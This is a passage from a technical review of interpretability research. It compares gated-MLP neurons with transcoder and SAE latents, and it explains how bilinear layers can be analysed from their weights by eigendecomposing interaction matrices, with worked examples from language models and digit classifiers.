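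For many of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze studied closely, one sign reached much larger activations than the other and was often easier to interpret. Some neurons may therefore need only one unit instead of two. Gerstner and Schütze chose the neurons from the last layers and expected them to be interpretable, so the pattern may not be typical.

One of these neurons matters even when its gate is not open. Its positive activations suppress the word "again", and its two rows have a cosine of $-0.72$, so its negative limit is six times its positive one. When "again" is a plausible next word, for example after "once", the gate value is slightly below zero. SiLU is then slightly negative too, and multiplying it by a positive $u$ gives a small negative activation, which promotes "again". Keeping only the strongest neurons on each token would discard most effects of this kind.

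### Circuits made of a few hundred neurons

The claim that neurons are usable units rests partly on circuit tracing. A circuit is a small set of units that can produce some behaviour of the model while everything else is held at its average. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They scored every neuron on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones, and replaced all other activations with their averages on held-out sentences.

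About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron on two different tokens as two, were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the correct verb almost perfectly. The model has 458,752 neurons in total. Circuits built from SAE latents were no smaller at equal accuracy.

Two choices explain why earlier work had found neurons less sparse. Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's *output* as the neurons. Each of those coordinates is a mixture of all the real neurons, and using the activations before $W_{\text{down}}$ made circuits about 100 times smaller. The other choice was the scoring method. Arora and colleagues freeze the sigmoid factor $s$ inside SiLU at its value on the current token, so that the neuron becomes $s \cdot g \cdot u$ with a constant $s$. They also freeze attention and normalisation. The neuron's gradient is then

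$$s\,(u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}})$$

The dot product of this gradient with the input is $2s \cdot g \cdot u$, twice the neuron's activation, because the input enters through both the gate row and the up row. Halving it makes the contributions of earlier units add up to the activation, with half the credit passing through each row. With an older scoring method, the neurons were still somewhat less sparse than SAE latents. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs but not with transcoders, so their result doesn't show how neurons compare with replacements that model the layer's computation.

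They also asked the chat version of the model questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons, and they selected 23 with clear descriptions by hand. These fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They labelled each neuron with the sign of its activation. Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group produced capitals of other states. Rescaling a single neuron in layer 23, which fires negatively, switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

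Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same scoring method on Gemma 3 27B, whose chat version shows signs of distress when a user repeatedly rejects its answers to impossible puzzles. They filtered the candidates with another language model and multiplied the output weights of the remaining 41 neurons by $-4$. The share of conversations with a high distress rating fell from 66% to 31%, and scores on two general benchmarks didn't change.

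These circuits have few neurons but many connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons on the agreement task, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to recover 80% of the model's preference. They say their main limitation is that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to read easily.

### Latents that copy neurons

Some transcoder latents also closely match single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared every latent in 13 public transcoders with every sign-split neuron in the same layer. They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder matches a neuron's effective encoder and its decoder matches the same neuron's output direction, with both cosines above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so matches this close don't arise by chance. In most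 of the transcoders, the matching latents formed a visibly separate cluster.

The table gives their share of the dictionary and of all latent activations. The first two columns of figures are for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, with a threshold of 0.6. The last column is an average over the second half of the layers, with a stricter threshold of 0.7.

| Model | Share of latents | Share of activations | Share of activations, later half, stricter |
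|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32k latents | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131k latents | 16.2% | 59.2% | not given |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.0% | 56.1% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 55% |

A small part of the dictionary can account for most of the activations because neuron features fire, on average, more than ten times as often as other latents. The steady rise with Gemma 3 model size is less certain because it disappears under the stricter threshold. Neuron features are much rarer in the first half of the layers in most models. In the sparser Gemma 3 4B transcoder, they account for 22% of activations in those layers under the stricter threshold.

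The shares depend on the transcoder's training as well as on the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Neuron features supplied about 47% of activations in the JumpReLU versions, regardless of width. In the TopK versions with 64 active latents, they supplied 25% at a width of 32,000 latents and 13% at a million. Neuron features supply about half of all activations in the public transcoders for the later layers, but that share isn't a property of the gated layers.

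A neuron feature copies its neuron, but only on some of the inputs where the neuron is active. In Google's sparser Gemma 3 4B transcoder, a matched neuron typically has two such features, and each fires about a third as often as the neuron ranks among the 32 strongest. A pair of ReLU latents with high thresholds would behave this way. The neuron's activation predicts almost perfectly whether the latent fires when both encoder and decoder match well, but it often predicts poorly when only the decoder matches.

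### Which latents reproduce the layer's response

Copies could be numerous but unimportant, so Shabalin and Piotrowski split the Jacobian of the sparser Gemma 3 4B transcoder into two sums, one over neuron features and one over all other active latents, and compared each with the real layer's Jacobian. The neuron features alone had an alignment of about 0.3, matching the whole transcoder, while the other latents had about 0.05. (Another evaluation in the same paper gives 0.20 for the whole transcoder, so the absolute level is uncertain.) All six Gemma transcoders they tested showed this pattern in late layers, except that the other latents did better in the last few.

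In the simplest case, the measure doesn't favour latents that copy a neuron, even though the layer's Jacobian is itself a sum over neurons. Suppose two neurons are active and contribute perpendicular terms of equal size. A latent that copies one of them has an alignment of 0.71 with their joint Jacobian, and so does a latent that averages the two neurons' input directions and their output directions. A latent representing a group of neurons that fire together could therefore score as well as a copy, so the low figure for the other latents needs some further explanation.

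In late layers, keeping as many of the strongest neurons as the transcoder has active latents, with no learned correction, gave an alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders did. Each kept neuron contributes its exact gradient on the current token, with the slope and direction that $g$ and $u$ give it there. A neuron feature has one slope for all tokens, so it can't match that even when its weights are a perfect copy. The gap between neurons and transcoders is some of the best evidence that input-dependent response matters in a real gated layer, though missing neurons and imperfect copies also contribute to it.

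All of this concerns small changes in the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test whether the same latents predict the effect of a large intervention, and they measured alignment only on JumpReLU transcoders.

### What survives a different random start

If a latent describes something real in the layer, it should reappear in another training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random initial weights. They counted a latent as stable if the other run had a latent whose encoder and decoder vectors both had cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

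| Latents | Stable latents | Stable latents that copy a neuron | Share of activations from stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9,800 | 78% | 29.6% |
| 128k | 16,500 | 67% | 21.6% |
| 256k | 20,400 | 62% | 20.4% |
| 1M | 22,000 | 48% | 13.7% |

The number of stable latents grows slowly and levels off near 20,480, the number of sign-split neurons in the layer. In a transcoder with a million latents, more than 86% of activations come from latents that a second training run didn't reproduce. Retraining such a transcoder would therefore change most of the units in any circuits read from it.

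Many of the unstable latents hardly moved during training, which weakens the inference that they are arbitrary. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents, the median latent that isn't a neuron feature ended with a cosine of 0.48 to its random starting encoder. Two runs start from unrelated directions, so if a latent keeps a cosine of $c$ with its start in both runs, the two encoders can have a cosine of at most about $1 - c^2$ with each other, even if training added the same component to each. At $c = 0.48$ the limit is 0.77, barely above the cut-off for a match, and beyond $c = 0.55$ no match is possible. The test therefore partly measures how much of the random initialization remained after training.

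JumpReLU training moved most of the active latents well away from their starting directions. At 262,000 latents, a JumpReLU transcoder had about 13,000 neuron features and 67,000 stable latents, so at least 54,000 latents were reproducible without copying any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this number but don't explain it. It contradicts the strongest form of their thesis, that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the layer. Google's Gemma 3 transcoders also use JumpReLU.

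They also tried initializing each encoder to a neuron's direction. This raised the share of latents whose encoder had a cosine above 0.5 with some neuron from 11% to 92%. At 32 active latents, FVU got slightly worse, rising from 0.195 to 0.209, while KL fell from 1.29 to 1.16. Very different dictionaries can therefore fit almost equally well, so reconstruction error does little to settle which encoder directions a transcoder should have.

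### Addition in Llama 3.1 8B

The transcoder's latents can be compared with the 28 neurons in layer 18 that are known to carry out addition in this model. These neurons write to a 16-dimensional part of the output. In the widest public transcoder for this layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents, out of 131,072, whose decoders lie largely in the same 16 dimensions. Of these, 63 had decoders close to one of the 28 neurons, and their activations across all pairs of operands from 1 to 99 resembled that neuron's.

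Removing the contributions of all 87 latents is what cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing the 28 neurons left 23.6%.

Removing the other 24 latents alone had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that they are artifacts of training. But removing the 63 close copies alone only lowered accuracy to 75.2%, and removing the 24 as well lowered it by about another 45 percentage points. The 24 most likely carry a weaker version of the same signal, enough to keep many answers right when the copies are gone. They were also harder to explain, because predicting their activations took all 28 neurons together.

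### What single neurons don't represent

Neurons scored higher on average than transcoder latents in sparse probing, a standard test of whether a unit detects a concept. A researcher picks the single unit that best separates examples of a concept from other text, and measures the separation by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 113 tasks, such as identifying sentiment or programming language, Gemma 3 4B neurons averaged 0.877 and transcoder latents 0.849. Neurons scored higher on 70 tasks, latents on 18, and the rest were ties. Neurons also had the higher average in all eight other comparisons.

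Single transcoder latents detect rarer and more specific concepts better than single neurons do. For the 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured the AUC for telling a phrase from text with only one of its words. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best single latent averaged 0.988 and the best single neuron 0.891. Eight neurons together reached 0.991, so the neurons did carry the information, but it was spread across several of them. If a transcoder turns phrases into single latents, its reader doesn't have to recognise combinations of neurons.

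The size of this benefit depends on how the transcoder is trained. In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the chosen latent contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. The plain TopK transcoder for Qwen 3 4B reached only 2.6%, and a Qwen transcoder trained so that smaller subsets of its latents must also reconstruct well reached 21.7%. The difference between latents and neurons may be smaller in mixture-of-experts models, because they have many more neurons. In Gemma 4 26B, the neurons of the routed experts matched 20.1% of the phrases, while Gemma 3 4B's neurons matched none.

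Individual neurons are also ambiguous when they activate below their peak. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by showing a language model ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asking it which unit a further excerpt activates. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder latents when the excerpts came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range of activations.

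When Gemma 3 4B is asked to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 fire. One also responds to "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to words that sound like "ted". No neuron is specific to "red", but a TopK transcoder has two latents that fire only on "red", and their decoders are close to weighted sums of a few neurons' output vectors. For one of these latents, a combination of four neurons has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for the closest single neuron.

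Latents that aren't copies may often be refinements of this kind. When a latent in the sparser Gemma 3 4B transcoder fires, the neuron nearest to it in weights is among the layer's 128 strongest 63% of the time on average, against about 1% by chance. These latents could be useful even though they add little to the Jacobian, because they would indicate why a neuron is firing.

### Lower KL with more variance missing

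Neurons and transcoders can be compared directly by replacing the MLP layers with each and measuring how much the model's predictions change. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski's replacement built from the strongest sign-split neurons failed badly at first, with high KL and an FVU above 1. They think the cause is the normalisation that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP layer.

They then fitted a correction. If $y$ is the output of the kept neurons, the replacement's output is

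$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b$$

where $W_{\text{recon}}$ is a square matrix that starts as the identity. It has 6.6 million entries per layer in Gemma 3 4B, against 1.3 billion weights in the transcoder. The map sees only the kept neurons, so it can't recover information that exists only in the discarded ones.

The correction brought the neuron replacements' KL below the transcoders' in every model tested, but their FVU stayed higher. Adding a learned linear path from the layer's input lowered their FVU further, to below the transcoders', but didn't improve KL. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

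Comparing the replacements with and without the linear path gives good evidence for this, because they differ only in that path and had the same training objective. The linear path recovers real variance, but the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text barely depend on that variance.

The comparison with transcoders is less fair. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the neuron correction on a combination of FVU and KL, but trained the transcoders only on reconstruction. A small matrix trained to reduce KL can correct errors that don't depend on which units are kept, and the paper describes no such correction for the transcoders. Fitting the same kind of matrix to each transcoder's output would show how much of the neurons' advantage comes from the neurons rather than the correction.

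KL also varies widely between transcoders with similar reconstruction. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Google's sparser transcoder had an FVU of 0.156 and a KL of 4.59, while Shabalin and Piotrowski's own TopK transcoder with 64 active latents had an FVU of 0.166 and a KL of 0.77. The two FVU figures aren't strictly comparable, because Google's transcoders predict the output after the extra normalisation. Still, the KL differed sixfold, so a weak result for one set of transcoders is little evidence about transcoders in general.

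Attribution graphs, which trace each unit's influence on a prediction, give a different ranking. The replacement score is the share of that influence that passes through identified units rather than reconstruction errors. On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's transcoders scored higher than the strongest neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. The variance that neurons leave out appears in the graph as error terms with no interpretation, even if it hardly affects the average prediction.

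An average over web text can hide effects that matter on only a few tokens. If the weaker neurons changed the prediction by 2 nats on one token in a thousand, the average KL would rise by 0.002, too little to notice beside values near 1. The replacement experiment therefore supports ignoring the missing variance only for explaining typical next-token predictions. A researcher looking for rare behaviour would have to measure KL on the text where that behaviour occurs.

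## The case for reading products from the weights of bilinear layers

A replacement test covers only the text that researchers run through it, and labels based on the text that activates a neuron or latent have the same limit. Bilinear layers offer a way around this because researchers can compute the coefficients of the layers' quadratic outputs from the weights. On this view, researchers should use bilinear layers and read the coefficients instead of training a second network to imitate each one.

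### A sum over pairs of features

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, worked out the algebra. Each output coordinate $m$ of a bilinear layer is a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates:

$$\text{MLP}(x)_m = \sum_{j,k} B_{mjk}\,x_j\,x_k, \qquad B_{mjk} = \sum_i (W_{\text{down}})_{mi}\,(W_{\text{gate}})_{ij}\,(W_{\text{up}})_{ik}$$

$B$ is a third-order tensor, an array of numbers with three indices instead of a matrix's two. The layer multiplies $B$ by $x$ along two of these indices, and each multiplication is linear, so the tools of linear algebra apply. For a layer with 512 input dimensions and 2,048 neurons, $B$ has 134 million entries, compared with about 3 million weights in the layer, so in practice researchers compute only the slices they need.

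Now write the input as a sum of features, $x = \sum_j a_j d_j$, where $d_j$ is a feature's direction and $a_j$ its strength. The output becomes

$$\sum_{j,k} a_j\,a_k\,B(d_j, d_k)$$

where $B(d_j, d_k)$ is the output vector that the tensor assigns to that pair of directions. Every term involves at most two features. A researcher can therefore study the pairs one at a time and add up the results.

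An ungated ReLU layer cannot, in general, be written as a sum of single-feature and pair terms. Let $p$, $q$ and $s$ each be 0 or 1. The neuron $\text{ReLU}(p+q+s-2)$ outputs 1 when all three are on and 0 otherwise. If a sum of single-feature and pair terms is zero whenever at most two features are on, then every term in it is zero, so the sum is also zero when all three are on. Because a bilinear layer computes only such sums, an exact three-way condition needs at least two bilinear layers.

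Sharkey describes both ReLU and bilinear layers as multiplying the output of a linear map, entry by entry, by a second vector. In a ReLU layer, this vector consists of ones and zeros, and the only general way to find out which entries are ones is to run the layer. In a bilinear layer, the vector is $W_{\text{gate}}x$, which, like the output it multiplies, is linear in the input.

He also inserted the formula into a one-layer transformer. A token's embedding reaches the MLP either directly or through one of the attention heads, and both projections take the sum as input. With 12 heads, there are 13 routes into each projection, so the final formula has a term for each of the 169 pairs of routes. The attention scores in these terms still depend on the text.

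Sharkey's larger hope is that even if a network can represent exponentially many features, too many to list, researchers might still understand a smaller set of parts and the rules by which the layer combines them. The note has no experiments, and Sharkey says whether this works is an empirical question.

### From an output direction to eigenvectors

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, with Sharkey among them, turned the tensor into a working method. It starts from a direction $r$ in the layer's output, for example the direction that raises a classifier's score for the digit 5. Neuron $i$ writes along its output direction $w_i$, so it contributes $(r \cdot w_i)\,g_i\,u_i$ along $r$. Adding up the neurons gives

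$$r \cdot \text{MLP}(x) = x^{\top} Q\,x, \qquad Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (r \cdot w_i)\left(w_{\text{gate},i}\,w_{\text{up},i}^{\top} + w_{\text{up},i}\,w_{\text{gate},i}^{\top}\right)$$

$Q$ is the interaction matrix for $r$. Each neuron appears in it twice, once in each order, with half the weight. This changes nothing, because $g \cdot u$ and $u \cdot g$ are the same number, and it makes $Q$ symmetric. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $v_k$, so

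$$r \cdot \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(v_k \cdot x)^2$$

Each term squares the projection of the input onto one direction, and it increases the output if $\lambda_k$ is positive and decreases it if $\lambda_k$ is negative. The formula holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. Because it has no cross terms, a researcher can interpret each eigenvector separately. Keeping only the terms whose eigenvalues have the largest absolute values gives the best approximation of $Q$ with that number of terms.

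The smallest example is a single neuron that writes along $r$ with weight 1. Suppose its gate and up rows are perpendicular and have length 1, and use $g$ and $u$ as coordinates. Then

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ and eigenvectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. At $g = 3$ and $u = 1$, the squared projections are $16/2 = 8$ and $4/2 = 2$. Half of 8 minus half of 2 is 3, which is the product. These are the same two squares that take up to twenty ReLU latents to approximate within 1%.

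If the rows have cosine $c$ instead, the eigenvalues are $(1+c)/2$ and $-(1-c)/2$, which are also the bounds on the neuron's activation for an input of length 1. The eigenvectors still lie along the sum and the difference of the rows. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that these are also the effective encoders for strongly active neurons in Gemma.

With more neurons, the interaction matrix does something that a neuron-by-neuron reading can't. Take again a neuron that computes $(p+q)^2$ and another that computes $(p-q)^2$ and writes in the opposite direction. Their matrices add up to

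$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is the matrix of $4pq$. The squares cancel before anyone looks at the result, so it doesn't matter how the layer has spread the computation over its neurons.

Pearce and colleagues argue that this exactness could support guarantees about a model. If a researcher drops all eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the output along $r$ changes by at most $\varepsilon \lVert x \rVert^2$ on any input. If normalisation fixes $\lVert x \rVert^2$ at the layer's width, say 512, then $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gives a bound of about 5, while an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 0.6 can contribute up to 307. Transcoders have no such bound, so a researcher can only measure their error on the text at hand.

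### What a square can't tell apart

A squared projection has the same value for $x$ and $-x$. The bilinear neuron also outputs 3 both at $g = 3$, $u = 1$ and at $g = -3$, $u = -1$, while a ReLU latent that reads $g + u$ outputs 4 at the first input and 0 at the second. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) explain that a ReLU latent depends on which side of a plane the input lies on, while a squared projection depends only on the input's distance from the plane.

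An eigenvector's overall sign is arbitrary, because $v$ and $-v$ give the same squares. If $v$ points towards "angry" and away from "calm", a large square could come from either kind of text. To find out which occurs, the researcher has to look at inputs or know from another source that only one sign is possible.

A bilinear layer isn't confined to functions that ignore sign, though. If a neuron's gate reads something that is always present with strength $k$, the neuron outputs $k \cdot u$, a linear function with the sign of $u$ intact. Biases have the same effect, because

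$$(g + b)(u + c) = g u + c\,g + b\,u + b c$$

contains linear terms and a constant as well as the product. Pearce and colleagues handle biases by appending a coordinate that is always 1 to the input, after which the eigenvector method applies unchanged. They found that training often fails to make use of the extra terms, and they left biases out of most of their models because performance didn't suffer.

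*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) starts from the same eigendecomposition but changes the activation.

### An image classifier with a known answer

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a puzzle from an interpretability contest. The puzzle's network labels images of handwritten digits as true or false, and contestants had to find the rule it was trained on. The label is true if the image is very similar to one particular picture of a 1 or to that picture's negative. Earlier solvers had needed the original dataset and a hint about what to look for.

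Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and took the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs as $r$. The interaction matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was a picture of the target 1. The other eigenvalues were close to zero, and the few other eigenvectors that had any effect sharpened the boundary around the training images. These eigenvectors disappeared with stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting quirks of its training data.

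The method recovered the rule from the weights alone, but the test favored the method in two ways. The method doesn't work on the contest's own network, so Pearce and colleagues decoded a network they had trained to be decodable. The rule also treats an image and its negative alike, as a squared projection does. Even so, the network needed biases for this task to learn a proper threshold between true and false.

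### Reading digits from the weights

Pearce and colleagues trained small networks with an embedding, one bilinear layer and an output layer to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, and used each digit's output direction as $r$. For the digit 5, the matrix has 512 eigenvalues. The largest positive one is 0.14, the most negative is $-0.18$, and nearly all the others are negligible. Projected back to pixels, the top two positive eigenvectors show the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, in two positions, and the next two show the lower part. The negative ones are harder to describe. One matches an upward curve in the top right corner, where a 5 has its horizontal stroke.

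The negative terms can decide the classification. Pearce and colleagues looked at a badly drawn 5 that produced about equally strong positive terms for 5, 6 and 8. The network classified it correctly because the negative terms for 5 were by far the weakest, so the positive terms alone would not have explained the result.

Three further results suggest that the eigenvectors describe the networks and aren't specific to one training run. Across five runs of the same size, the top eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Pearce and colleagues built patterns from the eigenvectors alone, without running the network, and added them to images. These patterns lowered accuracy much more than randomly shuffled versions did and shifted the network's answers towards the intended digit.

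How clear the pictures are depends on how the network was trained. Without regularisation, the eigenvectors picked out stray pixels at the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting, and Pearce and colleagues used those pixels to fool the network. When they added random noise to the training images, the eigenvectors looked like digits. Accuracy rose from 97.6% without noise to 98.1% with a moderate amount, and fell to 97.2% with the strongest. The method can therefore expose a network's reliance on stray pixels, but the clean strokes in the published pictures come from networks whose training favoured them.

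Similar networks trained on pictures of clothing had eigenvectors that detect edges, such as those of the gap between trouser legs. Ignoring sign helps here because an edge can have its dark side on the left or the right.

### Output features in small language models

The output directions are given in a one-layer image classifier, but nobody knows which directions matter in the middle of a language model. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the MLP layers' inputs and outputs and used the encoder directions of the output SAEs as $r$. They did this for three language models they had trained with bilinear MLPs: a 6-layer model of simple children's stories with 33 million parameters, and two models of web text, one with 12 layers and 162 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 335 million. The SAEs used TopK with 30 active latents and had four times as many latents as the layer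 has dimensions.

The main question was how many eigenvectors it takes to predict an output latent's activation. The test compared the truncated sum over eigenvectors with the latent's actual activation on tokens where the latent is active, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector and rose steadily as more were added. With two eigenvectors, most latents had a correlation above 0.75. Low correlations occurred mostly in latents with small activations.

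Two eigenvectors per latent are far fewer than one would expect to need for a matrix with hundreds of eigenvalues, and this is the strongest result in favour of the method on language. The fit is still loose by the standards of reconstruction, since a correlation of 0.75 means that the two eigenvectors account for about 56% of the variance in the latent's activation. The correlation also ignores tokens where the latent is off, so it doesn't penalise a truncated sum for wrongly predicting a strong activation there. Such errors would mislead a researcher who used the sum to predict when the latent fires.

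The result also depends heavily on the SAE. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on one layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their latents with two eigenvectors:

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised error of the SAE | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Loss recovered by the SAE | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
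| Mean correlation with two eigenvectors | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The usual quality measures hardly moved while the correlation more than tripled. In the SAEs with little training, the eigenvectors predicted one group of latents well and another badly, and the bad group shrank with training. Pearce and colleagues interpret this as a hidden transition near convergence. A favourable explanation is that SAE training slowly finds the directions that the layer computes, and that these are simple functions of the input. If so, the correlation would be a useful new test of an SAE. But the mean was still rising at the longest training time, so its final value is unknown, and a researcher who had stopped early would have concluded that the layer's products can't be read from a few eigenvectors.

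### A circuit for "not"

Pearce and colleagues describe only one circuit in detail, from layer 4 of the children's-story model, and they say they cherry-picked it. Two output latents fire on words such as "not" and "never". One promotes words such as "good" and "safe", and the other promotes words such as "bad" and "hurt". Their decoder directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine of $-0.975$.

Pearce and colleagues used the matrix $Q$ of the latent that promotes the positive words to compute how strongly each pair of input latents interacts. Input latents for negative sentiment interact strongly with input latents for negation, but neither group interacts much with itself, so the layer needs both. If the story so far makes a bad word likely and the current word is "not", the output switches to promoting a good word. In *Bilinear Decomposition*, a web page about the work, Pearce, Dooms and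 colleagues (2024) describe this as an AND operation whose output has the opposite sentiment.

The eigenvalues follow the pattern of the smallest example. One is 0.62, another is $-0.66$, and the rest are much smaller. Let $s$ be the strength of negative sentiment and $n$ the strength of negation, and suppose for simplicity that their directions are perpendicular and lie exactly between the two eigenvectors. The output is then

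$$0.62\,\frac{(s+n)^2}{2} - 0.66\,\frac{(s-n)^2}{2}$$

With negative sentiment alone ($s = 1$, $n = 0$), the terms are 0.31 and $-0.33$, which almost cancel. With negative sentiment and negation ($s = 1$, $n = 1$), the output is 1.24. With positive sentiment and negation ($s = -1$, $n = 1$), it is $-1.32$, and the other latent activates instead. In the real layer, these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's activation when it was active, and 0.76 when the activation was large.

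A transcoder could represent the same circuit with a latent for each combination of sentiment and negation, and it might do so accurately because both features are nearly on/off. The bilinear analysis also gives the rule behind the output, a product of sentiment and negation, which covers strengths and combinations absent from the sampled text. Pearce and colleagues don't report how many of the other output latents can be explained this simply.

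### Autoencoders with second-order latents

If the layers compute products, it is natural to ask whether products also make good latents for a sparse dictionary. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, tried this on the residual stream of Qwen3-0.6B, a gated model. Each latent multiplies two projections of the activation vector $x$:

$$f_j(x) = (l_j \cdot x)(r_j \cdot x)$$

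The autoencoder reconstructs the matrix $x x^{\top}$ of all products of two coordinates, rather than $x$ itself, which is a linear problem given the latents. Storing this matrix for every token would take too much memory, but the reconstruction error depends only on dot products between latents, so training doesn't require computing the matrix. Dooms and Gauderis trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents in about ten minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

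Unlike ReLU latents, these latents can be negative, have no sharp threshold, and take the same value on $x$ and $-x$. Their advantage is that a weighted sum of them is also a quadratic function, whose matrix a researcher can decompose into eigenvectors. A sum of ReLU latents has no such simple description.

A circle shows what this adds. If a model stores something on a circle in the plane of two perpendicular unit directions $a$ and $b$, then

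$$(a \cdot x)^2 + (b \cdot x)^2$$

is the same everywhere on the circle, so a single second-order latent can detect the whole of it. ReLU latents have to cover it piece by piece. The latent doesn't give the position on the circle, however. A second-order latent that does vary along a centred circle has the same value at opposite points, and for the ten digits placed at steps of 36 degrees it could never separate 0 from 5. The circle that Dooms and Gauderis found for the first digits of years is off-centre. That removes the problem, because the constant offset turns part of the square into a linear term.

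The bilinear autoencoders reconstructed $xx^{\top}$ better than a TopK SAE in most layers, but Dooms and Gauderis note that the comparison is uneven. The SAE was trained to reconstruct $x$, so they doubled its error, because an error in $x$ roughly doubles when measured on $xx^{\top}$. The SAE also had only 50 active latents per token. The bilinear autoencoder has no such limit, and its penalty only encourages each latent to be strong on few tokens. When they added a TopK step, they needed more than 500 active latents per token to match the version without one. About 2% of the latents stayed active on most tokens despite the penalty.

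To look for curved structures, they grouped latents that interact, combined each group into one quadratic function, and plotted activations in the space of its top three eigenvectors. Roughly half of about 50 candidates showed some structure beyond straight lines, though most concepts were still mainly linear. They chose the published pictures by hand but also show some random latents. In one of these, words such as "global" share a latent with words such as "believe", apparently only because the two directions happen to lie in the same subspace.

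In the follow-up, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues compared latents with one direction each, latents that combine a few directions, and unrestricted quadratic latents on Qwen 3.5 0.8B. Error fell in that order in every layer they tested, and results on Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B were consistent with this. Five dimensions were enough to describe most of the latents that combine a few directions, but the unrestricted latents used nearly all dimensions, so the simple structure appeared only when it was imposed during training.

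One argument for squared latents over linear ones is weaker than it looks. It rests on a proof that in high dimensions a random input is much less likely to activate a squared latent, with a ratio of about $10^{-56}$ at a width of 1,024 and a threshold of ½. But the proof applies the same threshold to the projection and to its square. A square above ½ requires a projection with magnitude above 0.71, so the linear latent has a much lower threshold. With matched thresholds, the squared latent would fire twice as often, because it fires for both positive and negative projections.

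Bilinear autoencoders model a layer's input and output activations, not the computation between them, so these results don't measure how well such an autoencoder could replace a SwiGLU or GeGLU layer. They do suggest that gated models store some information in forms that single directions capture only in pieces.

### Directions from elsewhere, and interactions without end

Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that the need for output directions is a limitation. Once someone has chosen an output direction $r$, the eigenvectors depend only on the weights. In deep models, however, $r$ comes from an SAE, which depends on the training text, the training time and the random initialization. A transcoder depends on data at the layer's input, at its output and in between, while the analysis of a bilinear layer depends on data only through the choice of $r$. This is an improvement, but it falls short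 of the analysis from weights alone that the image experiments suggest.

Pearce and colleagues offer a method for when no directions are available. They flatten the tensor into a matrix with one row per output coordinate and one column per pair of input coordinates, then take its singular value decomposition. This gives the output directions with the largest weights, each with its own interaction matrix. On the digit classifier, the strongest direction put 1, 4 and 7, which have a long upright stroke, on one side and digits with a strong horizontal stroke, mainly 5, on the other. Pearce and colleagues found this no more interpretable than analyzing one digit at a time, and they didn't report trying it on a language model, where it would matter most.

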